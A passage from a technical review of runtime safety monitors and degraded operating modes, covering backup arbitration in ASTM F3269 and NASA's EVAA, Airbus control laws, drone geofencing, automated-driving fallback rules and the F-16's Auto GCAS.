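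When several backups are available, the monitor must have a priority scheme. "Available" means that a backup is working and fits the situation, so swerving would not count while another car occupies the next lane. ASTM suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome, but leaves the scheme to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues placed arbitration inside the monitor, but accept that other designers may prefer to put it in the switch. They list arbitration among the problems that need more research.

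#### Graceful degradation in the draft and the final text

Nagarajan and colleagues wrote their paper while the second edition was still a draft. They considered it possible, and perhaps desirable, for a system to switch from one backup to another and so lose its capabilities gradually. But they reported that the committee had left this out of the requirements because it depended too much on the individual design.

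The published standard goes further than their account by requiring the monitor to support switches between backups, as well as from the primary controller to a backup and back. It also requires the priority scheme. The term "graceful degradation" appears only in the definition of a recovery function, which may allow it. A designer can therefore meet the standard with a monitor that moves between backups in any order, including straight from a mild response to an emergency landing. The standard does not require a mode in which the primary controller keeps working with less authority.

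### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA designed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to solve the arbitration problem for drones and small aircraft. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), project leader Mark Skoog explained that a single monitor for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it supervised. EVAA therefore has a separate monitor for each hazard, such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or leaving the approved airspace. Skoog compares this to a pilot who assesses the terrain, then the traffic.

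Separate monitors can give contradictory instructions. One may turn the aircraft away from a hillside and towards another aircraft, while another does the opposite. A component called the Moral Compass decides between them:

1. Each monitor that detects a hazard requests control.
2. It uses a shared set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence $c_i$ of being refused control.
3. The Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence, $i^* = \arg\max_i c_i$.

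EVAA's rules put human safety before property, and property before the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. In some circumstances, EVAA may let a drone crash to keep it from hitting an aircraft with people on board. The software does not fix the weights on these priorities, so a regulator or another authority can supply them. The weights can also differ by location, for example between open country and a city.

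This ranking can lead to a poor choice because it orders monitors rather than manoeuvres. Suppose hitting a piloted aircraft has a consequence value of 100 and flying a drone into a hillside has a value of 10. The air-collision monitor takes priority and requests a dive to the left, which avoids the aircraft but hits the hillside. A climb might have avoided both. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second version, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, includes a manoeuvre-selection function and a list of non-viable manoeuvres ordered by consequence. This suggests that the later design also accounts for how a manoeuvre would affect the other hazards.

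Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* lists the ways EVAA extends the standard's first edition. One is a second switch, which selects what the aircraft should do when its own equipment degrades. The safety monitors keep working during such an emergency, so an aircraft making a forced landing can still be protected against collisions. Another is that the backups work through the aircraft's existing autopilot. An EVAA monitor requests a manoeuvre rather than flying the aircraft itself, and a small program called a coupler translates the request for the autopilot. This makes the software easier to move to a different aircraft.

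#### Flight and simulator tests

The first version of EVAA began flying on a small drone in May 2017. For this phase, the developers left the monitors unintegrated to see how they would interact. Skoog reports a flight near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, in which control passed between route following, the airspace monitor and the ground-collision monitor. He lists the resolution of conflicting monitors as an accomplishment. The test is evidence that arbitration can work on a real drone, but he does not give the number of flights or failures needed to judge how often it works.

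For the second version, NASA planned to give the software control in stages. It would first only read the sensors, then perform manoeuvres when an operator triggered them, and later act on its own to avoid the ground and other aircraft. The pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, so they used simulators. NASA reports that the simulated system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that the forced-landing function met or exceeded what a human pilot could do by sight in rural and wilderness areas. It gives no figures for either claim. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a report on the project, adds that EVAA resolved conflicts between several simultaneous hazards.

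Development has since moved to industry. In December 2025, the defence company Shield AI (2025) described an internal project to build an F3269-21-compliant multi-monitor system for its autonomous flight software. Shield AI is working with Level 5 Autonomy Labs, a company led by Skoog.

### Two backups for one robot

The multi-candidate Simplex architecture of Jäger and colleagues chooses between backups by calculating which can recover, without ranking hazards. On their delivery robot, which has to stay within a metre of its path, both backups use the same simple path-following method, but one drives at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. The slower backup can recover from more states, while the faster one usually returns the robot to its path sooner. Jäger and colleagues selected them from 24 settings of the method to get the largest safe region at each speed.

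#### Recovery profiles

The envelopes that engineers compute in advance for each backup form part of its *recovery profile*, along with the ellipsoid in which the backup is certain to settle and the longest time it needs to get there. That time tells the monitor how far ahead it has to look for bends. If $I$ is the list of curvature ranges it finds there, and $A_k$ is the set of recoverable states for range $k$, the backup's envelope at that moment is

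$$A_{\text{runtime}} = \bigcap_{k \in I} A_k$$

Each additional range can only shrink this envelope. Adding a second backup has the opposite effect, because a state is safe if it lies in either backup's envelope.

#### Choosing and changing backups

In each control cycle, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the robot. It then checks the backups in order, starting with the one that has the shortest worst-case recovery time. The first backup whose envelope contains the predicted state becomes the standby, and the monitor allows the command. If no envelope contains the state, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the standby chosen in an earlier cycle.

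Near the edge of the safe region, usually only the slower backup can still recover the robot, so recovery begins with it. As the robot gets closer to the path, its state may enter the faster backup's envelope, and the monitor can then switch to that backup, but only if the robot is already heading towards the path. Control returns to the primary controller once the robot is inside the ellipsoid, where no minimum dwell time is necessary.

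During a recovery, the monitor may switch only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time. With two backups there can be at most one switch, so the monitor cannot alternate between them. EVAA's ranking has no such limit. If two hazards have almost equal consequences, small changes in sensor readings could cause control to switch back and forth between their monitors, unless another rule prevents it.

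#### Three stages of testing

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to compute the envelopes. In every run, the primary controller steered in the wrong direction for three seconds. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each arrangement.

| Backups available | Average recovery time | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
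| Faster only | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

With both backups, the primary controller had the most room, and the robot recovered almost as quickly as with the faster backup alone. The comparison with the slower backup alone is less clear, because in those runs the primary controller also drove at 1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

The second stage was a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise. Predicting up to five control steps ahead was no longer enough to keep the robot inside its one-metre corridor with either backup, but predicting ten steps ahead was. On a winding path with both backups available, the robot's largest deviation in ten runs was 0.894 metres.

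The third stage used the physical robot on circular tracks, and here the second backup caused a problem. These are the combined results for three track curvatures when the monitor predicted ten steps ahead:

| Backups available | Interventions by the monitor | Times the robot left its corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 41 | 0 |
| Faster only | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 43 | 3 |

The violations occurred when the monitor switched to the faster backup during a recovery. The monitor makes this switch only when the state is inside the faster backup's envelope, which should make it safe, but the envelope comes from a simplified model, and a second switch relies on that model again when the robot is already far from its path. Three violations are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that two backups that each passed the test alone can fail in combination, so engineers also have to test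 the switches between them. Predicting 15 steps ahead removed the violations.

Jäger and colleagues then drove the robot along an urban test track, using a neural network trained on recordings of a human operator as the primary controller. The monitor predicted 12 steps ahead and intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to jumps in the reference path. The result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to show much about rare failures.

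The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks. The slowest decision used about 8% of the 50-millisecond control period. The robot has an Intel Core i7 processor, and a less powerful computer would take longer. The worst measured time is not a proven maximum, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal analysis of the gap between the worst and average times.

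### Alternative recoveries and tighter limits

In F3269-21, EVAA and multi-candidate Simplex, the system selects from several recoveries, each of which replaces the primary controller completely. Adding backups can enlarge the safe set or make a recovery smoother, but a mode between full primary control and complete replacement requires progressively tighter limits on the primary controller, with a backup taking over only at the last one.

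A designer could give the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s either a gentle backup that brakes at 2 m/s² from 100 metres or a hard one that brakes at 5 m/s² from 40 metres.

Acting at 100 metres leaves time to correct an error. If the brakes are worn and deliver a fifth less deceleration than the model assumes, the monitor has about five seconds to detect that the car is slowing too little. The car still stops in time if the monitor orders full braking by 17 metres from the wall. Gentle braking is also more comfortable for passengers and safer for any vehicle behind. The drawback is that the backup takes over on every approach, even when the primary controller would have stopped the car safely. For instance, the primary controller might have planned to brake at 4 m/s² from 60 metres and stop 10 metres short of the wall. The car also takes ten seconds to stop instead of seven.

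Switching at 40 metres leaves the primary controller in charge for another 60 metres, and the monitor never interrupts a controller that brakes in time. But it leaves no margin, so with the same worn brakes, the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The designer can add a margin by moving the switching point further back, which gives up part of the advantage of switching late.

A third option is to use the gentle-braking envelope as a speed limit and keep full braking in reserve. At $d$ metres from the wall, the limit is $\sqrt{4d}$ m/s, which gives 20 m/s at 100 metres and 14 m/s at 50. The primary controller still chooses the route, so it can slow down further and turn into a side street 50 metres before the wall. The gentle backup would have braked in a straight line and missed the turning.

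The speed limit also has drawbacks. A car driving at the limit approaches the wall as slowly as it would under the gentle backup. The designer needs a trusted component to enforce the limit and a rule for lifting it once the car has turned away from the wall.

F3269-21 can accommodate part of this design. It allows the trigger threshold to change during operation, so the threshold could fall with the speed limit as the car approaches the wall. But crossing the threshold makes the monitor switch to a backup, even if the primary controller drove only slightly too fast. To reduce the speed without replacing the controller, the designer would have to add a component that the standard does not describe, such as a safety filter between the primary controller and the switch.

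## Restricted operating modes in aircraft, drones and road vehicles

Although F3269-21 does not require an intermediate mode, many vehicles already limit what their primary controller may do. An airliner's computers limit how steeply the pilot can bank, a drone stays below a set height, and an automated car drives only on certain roads. Some of these limits stay the same for a whole trip, while others change when a component fails. It then matters whether the limits tighten or loosen, and who may restore them.

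### Flight envelope protection

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Modern fly-by-wire airliners all have some form of *flight envelope protection*, software that stops the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's aerodynamic and structural limits. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection. If its pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the wings. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.

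Envelope protection works like a safety filter with a human as the primary controller. The limit takes effect near the edge of the envelope and stops applying as the aircraft moves away from it, so nobody has to lift it. Pilots can also command the aircraft's maximum performance without having to judge where the limit is. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009 and ditched in the Hudson River, the protection was active in the last 150 feet of the descent, so the captain could hold the stick fully back with no risk of a stall.

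Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to overrule the limits. On the Boeing 777, pilots can exceed them by applying more force than usual to the controls. On the A320, extra force makes no difference, and the crew can exceed the limits only by switching the computers to a different mode.

Critics of the Airbus approach cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail. Hard limits would have prevented that manoeuvre. Airbus replied that its protection would have kept the aircraft level. The reply is reasonable if the protection is working when the trouble starts, but it does not address an aircraft already outside the envelope. Safety filters have the same weakness, since their guarantee covers only systems that start inside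 the safe set.

### Airbus control laws

Airbus calls the rules by which the computers translate stick movements into control surface movements *control laws*. After faults, the computers step down from normal law to alternate law and then to direct law. On the A320, the main differences are:

| Law | Typical trigger | Limits on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No fault, or a single fault | Load on the airframe, pitch, bank, stall and excessive speed |
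| Alternate | Several faults, such as the loss of two of the three air data units | The load limit remains. Pitch and bank limits disappear, and the pilot can overrule any remaining corrections for low or high speed |
| Direct | Further faults, or lowering the landing gear while in alternate law | None. The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the pilot trims the aircraft by hand |

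Each step gives the pilot more freedom and less help, so the aircraft's primary controller is less restricted in a degraded mode than it was before.

If the computers can no longer tell which airflow measurements are right, Airbus relies on a trained pilot instead of having the computers enforce the stall limit. The limit depends on those measurements, and a computer that enforces it with wrong ones can push the nose down in level flight. On Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, wrong data from one air data unit caused the aircraft to pitch down without a command.

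The Airbus pattern would be dangerous for an unverified controller. If a delivery robot's safety filter lost its distance sensor, the robot would drive on with no filter. The robot needs either a backup controller or a tighter limit that does not depend on the lost sensor, such as a maximum speed of walking pace.

The computers also determine when normal law returns. French investigators describe one rule for the A330 in their 2012 report on Air France Flight 447. If the airspeed value that the computers use drops by more than 30 knots within a second, they switch to alternate law for ten seconds. If the airspeed is then within 50 knots of its value before the drop, they return to normal law. Otherwise alternate law stays in force for the rest of the flight, even if the sensors recover a minute later.

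### Geofences and limits set by risk assessment

A *geofence* is a boundary on a map that a drone may not cross. It can enclose the area where the drone must stay or surround a place it must avoid, such as an airport. A monitor can enforce it using only the drone's position, however complicated the flight software is.

In Europe, operators of riskier drone flights derive such limits from a *specific operations risk assessment* (SORA). They estimate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines how strict the requirements are. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that authorities can then scale the rules for developing, maintaining and operating a drone to its mission. An operator can reduce the estimated risk by accepting limits. For example, a drone flying at half the speed hits a person with a quarter of the kinetic energy.

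SORA defines several zones for a planned flight. The drone normally stays in the *flight geography*. If it enters the surrounding *contingency volume*, the operator must use a prepared procedure to bring it back. If it leaves the contingency volume, the operator has lost control of the operation and must use emergency procedures, such as ending the flight. A *ground risk buffer* covers the ground beyond the volume's outer boundary, where a falling drone could land.

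The limits on area, height and speed depend on each other. NASA's SAFEGUARD, a geofencing system that works independently of the autopilot, continually calculates where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. According to Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, it orders an immediate landing if the predicted fall crosses the fence. Without wind or air resistance, a drone flying at speed $v$ and height $h$ travels this far while it falls:

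$$s = v\sqrt{2h/g}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s and a height of 120 metres, the distance is 99 metres, so the drone has to turn away from the fence at least that far in advance. At 10 m/s it can approach to 49 metres. Descending to 30 metres and keeping the speed at 20 m/s has the same effect. A system that reduced speed or height near the fence would let the autopilot continue its work closer to the boundary, whereas SAFEGUARD warns and then lands the drone.

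The limits from a risk assessment do not normally change during a flight. To widen them, the operator has to show in a new assessment that the larger operation is safe enough, and the aviation authority has to approve it.

In the German Aerospace Center's study of automated cargo aircraft, breaching the geofence ends the flight. The aircraft are meant to fly low over thinly populated land, which limits the harm from ending a flight. A good argument for this strict response is that if an aircraft has crossed its fence, the system meant to keep it inside is not working and cannot be trusted to bring it back. But a faulty position reading could also cause the loss of an aircraft and its cargo. An inner boundary that triggers a turn or a lower speed would make ending a flight necessary less often, as the contingency volume does in SORA.

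### NASA's tests of automatic mitigation

Ancel and colleagues tested a wider set of responses on a drone with eight rotors. An independent computer monitored a commercial autopilot and could change its flight mode. The main triggers were:

| Hazard | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | At the failure level of 6 satellites or a 10-metre position error | Land immediately |
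| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal below its minimum pulse length | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover |

If several hazards occur together, landing immediately takes priority over flying to the assigned place, and both take priority over hovering.

The response to a possible loss of control also depends on where the drone is. Once a second, the computer predicts where the drone would crash and estimates the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, how much shelter they have and how hard the drone would hit. It combines this probability with the likelihood of losing control. If both are low, the drone keeps flying. As they rise, the computer sends it to the assigned landing place or makes it land immediately.

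In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the computer only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, up to October 2023, it gave commands to the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were simulated, and the computer assumed a constant wind of 8 m/s, which raised the estimated likelihood of losing control. Whether it intervened then depended on the number of virtual people below.

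In one flight, the drone came too close to a virtual building twice and hovered each time. Later it approached a dense crowd while also close to a building, and the computer sent it towards the assigned landing place because that response ranks above hovering. Then, between two buildings and above an even denser crowd, it began to land immediately. The ranking worked as designed, but the drone began descending among the people the system was meant to protect. It might have been better to turn back before reaching the crowd or fly around it.

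The pilot took back control after each response. Ancel and colleagues did not test how well the autopilot carried out the manoeuvres after changing mode, and they write that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but not full validation. They analyse individual flights and do not report a rate of missed or false alarms. The tests are good evidence that an independent computer can detect several hazards and command a suitable mode quickly, but they give little indication of how often the drone would reach safety in a real city.

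The drone may resume its planned route under three conditions:

- the autopilot reports healthy navigation and velocity data;
- it has a valid set of waypoints;
- the pilot gives permission with the throttle setting.

All of these conditions can be met while the original hazard remains, so the monitor has to detect it at its next check. For example, when the pilot reconnected the computer above the densest crowd, the monitor immediately commanded a landing.

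All the responses interrupt the mission, even hovering, which is the mildest and is carried out by the ordinary autopilot. Ancel and colleagues attribute the short list of responses partly to the commercial autopilot, which offered only a few flight modes. They note that a full RTA system would need an independent, trusted controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the drone.

### Restricting the operational design domain after a fault

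An automated road vehicle has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It can leave this domain without a fault of its own. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of police diverting an automated lorry onto a road outside its domain. The lorry may then need to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is often a stop.

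Manufacturers define the domain for a vehicle whose parts all work. Colwell and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, propose adjusting it during the trip to match what the vehicle can still do. Their approach amounts to four steps:

1. Monitors detect a failed or weakened component.
2. The system determines which driving capabilities remain.
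3. It removes from the domain all conditions that require a lost capability.
4. If the vehicle is still inside the smaller domain, it drives on. If not, it moves to conditions that it can handle, or stops.

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and takes half a second to react. To stop within the distance $r$ that its sensors can see, it has to keep its speed low enough that

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10} \le r$$

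With a sensing range of 100 metres, the car can drive safely at up to 29 m/s (105 km/h). If a fault halves the range, the highest safe speed falls to 20 m/s (72 km/h). On a country road, the car continues its trip at the lower speed. On a motorway, 72 km/h might be dangerously slow, so the designer could remove motorways from the restricted domain and have the car leave at the next exit. If the car loses the radar that covers the lane to its left, it could keep its full speed but stop changing lanes to that side.

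This is an intermediate mode if the system also has a rule for restoring the full domain. The driving software still chooses the route and the manoeuvres, and a monitor can check speed, location and lane changes. The restriction can end when diagnostics show that the lost capability has returned, but an intermittent fault could then make the speed limit jump between 72 and 105 km/h. To prevent this, a designer could require ten minutes without a fault before the restriction ends, or a workshop inspection if the fault comes back.

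Determining what the vehicle can still do is harder. With 20 components that either work or fail, there are more than a million combinations, and many components can also fail partially. Engineers would have to group faults by their effect on driving and be cautious about combinations they had not studied. Colwell and colleagues built an implementation to show that the approach is feasible, but it does not show that restricted vehicles have fewer accidents.

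Public records are unlikely to fill that gap soon. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a rule that requires companies to report a test vehicle's system failure only if the test driver takes over or performs the fallback. A car that lost part of its sensor range and drove on more slowly would not appear in these reports.

### From takeover request to minimum risk manoeuvre

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while a person in the driver's seat remains ready to take over. It entered into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The sequence that leads to a stop is:

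1. **Checking the driver.** The system looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not had at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. After at most 15 seconds without a response, it requests a takeover.
2. **Requesting a takeover.** The system also makes this request if it detects a fault that affects its operation or approaches the end of the road on which it may drive. For an event known in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.
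3. **Escalating the request.** The warning must become more intense within four seconds.
4. **Continuing to drive.** The system keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop the car unless the situation requires it.
5. **Stopping.** If the driver has not taken over after at least ten seconds, the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it can start immediately and brake harder.
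6. **Staying stopped.** The system switches itself off when the car is stationary. The hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 metres to brake to a stop at 4 m/s². Unless the car slows down earlier, the system must therefore request a takeover at least 524 metres before the permitted road ends. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough.

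The ten seconds before the minimum risk manoeuvre resemble an intermediate mode because the system keeps driving and may slow down. But it cannot withdraw the takeover request and return to normal operation if the problem disappears. The request ends only when the driver takes over or the manoeuvre begins. Five seconds of heavy rain can therefore end automated driving until the driver activates the system again.

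After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver must switch the engine off and on before reactivating the system. The system's self-check must also find no fault that affects safe operation. The driver therefore has to choose deliberately to resume automated driving, while the system's own diagnostics provide the evidence that it is safe to do so.

Stopping in lane is simple but can be dangerous on a fast road. China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires systems with a human fallback to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

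### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one driving function. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules that include vehicles with no human fallback. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two parallel texts with different legal effects.

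UN Regulation 185, still a draft in October 2026, would allow countries to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, also gives early 2027 as the expected date. Meanwhile, the EU applies its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

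The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, does not automatically become national law. In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and can give written notice if it cannot do so.

Both texts distinguish driving features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, a feature that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the new texts' term for a minimal risk condition.

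A vehicle without a fallback user has to reach that condition on its own, and where it stops matters more because there may be nobody inside who can move it. In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE proposed clearer wording. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) asks that both types of feature aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. In a separate proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text does not define an unsafe stopping place. The text also does not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached the mitigated risk condition in such a place. Stopping just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a successful fallback.

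According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the working group had not fully explored how fallback differs between the two types of feature, so experts recommended leaving out an explanation until the next phase of work.

The new rules also differ from Regulation 157 in the kind of evidence they rely on. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer could use one to justify a restricted mode for a particular fault, such as a lower speed after losing a sensor, but would have to show that the vehicle still met the new rules' general standard, the safety of "a competent and careful human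 driver".

The global text is stricter about who may lift the restriction after a collision. The vehicle must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that help may be far away in some places. A car blocking a lane after a minor collision could cause further accidents while it waits. But the rule has a clear advantage, because the car may be unable to detect damage to its own sensors or a person lying underneath it.

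### Degraded operation in a driverless taxi service

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The car also has backup braking and steering. If a fault, a collision or a change in the weather prevents it from continuing the trip, it may pull over or stop where it is, depending on the road, the traffic and the extent of the failure.

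A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested a milder restriction. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they may proceed. The request restricts the car at that one junction until a person checks the situation and lifts the restriction. With lights out across much of the city, the cars sent so many requests that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park.

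This could happen without a fault in any individual car. A restriction that one person can lift in seconds worked for occasional problems, but the power cut affected many cars at once, and they all depended on the same group of people. The cars would need fewer confirmations if the software could lift the restriction itself at simple junctions, such as those where all other traffic had stopped. Waymo would then have to show that the software could recognise those junctions reliably.

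## People as the supervised controller and as the fallback

People were the fallback for automated cars during the San Francisco power cut. In the F-16, the pilot is instead the primary controller, and the automation supervises. A supervised pilot has to tolerate a monitor that occasionally takes control, while a fallback driver has to resume driving, often at short notice and after a long time with little to do.

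### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground after passing out under high acceleration, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

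The system repeats these steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with the terrain on a digital map, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. It ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain.

In the terms used earlier, this is a latched Simplex switch with an implicit safe set. A simple model shows how much height it needs. For an aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, which takes $t_r$ seconds to roll level and then pulls $n$ g, the height lost is roughly

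$$\Delta h \approx v\,t_r\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

At 200 m/s, with one second for the roll, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 240 metres of altitude, and recovering from a 60-degree dive takes about 680. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be too low for steep dives or too high for shallow ones.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor ordered him three times over the radio to recover, but he was unconscious. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre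 and pulled harder himself. Popular Science reports that the pilots in two similar cases in 2020 also woke during the pull-up and helped.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS in an order that looks wrong for a collision avoidance system:

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a failure in a supporting system. The pilot can interrupt any recovery |
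| 2. Do not interfere | No recovery during landing. The pilot can choose the level of protection or turn the system off |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer |

The first priority exists because the recovery maneuver can be fatal. If the navigation system wrongly reported which way was up, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore stays inactive after such a failure, which leaves the pilot without its protection until the fault clears. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions in exchange for fewer dangerous interventions.

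The second priority concerns whether the pilots are willing to use the system. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of requirements was critical to the system's acceptance.

### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid interfering, the system must act later than an alert pilot would. The developers measured this using *time available*, the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. When it reaches zero, the pull-up has to start immediately.

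In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. From these results the developers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They count an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less time available than that, because an aware pilot would already have acted.

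In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 100 metres of height per second. The 1.5-second criterion therefore allows the recovery to start up to 150 metres above the last possible point, or about 390 metres above the ground. Those 150 metres have to cover any error in the map, the measured position or the predicted path. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second, so it fell more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

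Pilots can choose between two settings. "Norm" has buffers that suit most flights. "Min" has smaller buffers to prevent unwanted recoveries when flying close to the ground, but it gives less protection. The pilot, who is the supervised controller, therefore sets how strict the monitor is. This is reasonable for a trained pilot who knows the purpose of the flight and wants to survive it. An unverified autopilot could select "min" whenever the buffers interfered with its task, so a trusted component would have to make the selection.

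### False alarms and the off switch

A *missed detection* occurs when the monitor fails to act before a collision. A *false alarm* is a recovery that the situation did not require. A larger buffer reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. The choice is easy for lift doors, because reopening them unnecessarily takes only a few seconds, but in a fighter an unnecessary 5 g pull-up can ruin a mission.

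One pilot told psychologists studying Auto GCAS that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Even a low error rate can produce many more false recoveries than genuine ones, because real emergencies are rare. If 600 F-16s each fly 250 hours a year and the system intervenes wrongly once in 10,000 hours, the fleet will have 15 false recoveries a year. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted ten saved aircraft in roughly the first six years, or fewer than two a year.

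A more sensitive monitor can then protect fewer people. For example, a hypothetical system that prevents 98% of collisions when running, but runs on only half of all flights, prevents 49% overall. One that prevents 90% when running, and runs on 95% of flights, prevents about 86%. This is why a collision avoidance system can save more lives if preventing collisions is not its first priority.

Pilots were sceptical at first. They did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme that profiled NASA's Mark Skoog. A save within weeks of the system's installation changed many minds. Hobbs and colleagues list other sources of trust:

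- The manoeuvre is the one that pilots learn in training, so they understand what the aircraft is doing.
- The head-up display shows when a recovery starts and ends.
- Test pilots trusted the system more once they knew that it was 98% reliable.
- Pilots can turn it off.

The last point seems paradoxical, but a pilot who can end an unwanted recovery has less reason to disable the system before take-off.

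The US Navy has tested for the same problem on its older F/A-18 Hornets, which received a related system for terrain warning and automatic recovery. The Defense Post reports 32 flights to evaluate the system's logic and its response to different dives, and 16 more to check that it did not activate unnecessarily over desert and mountains. The Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

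### What counts as a save

The highest official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the figure at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither source dates its count, so the counts may differ only because one is more recent.

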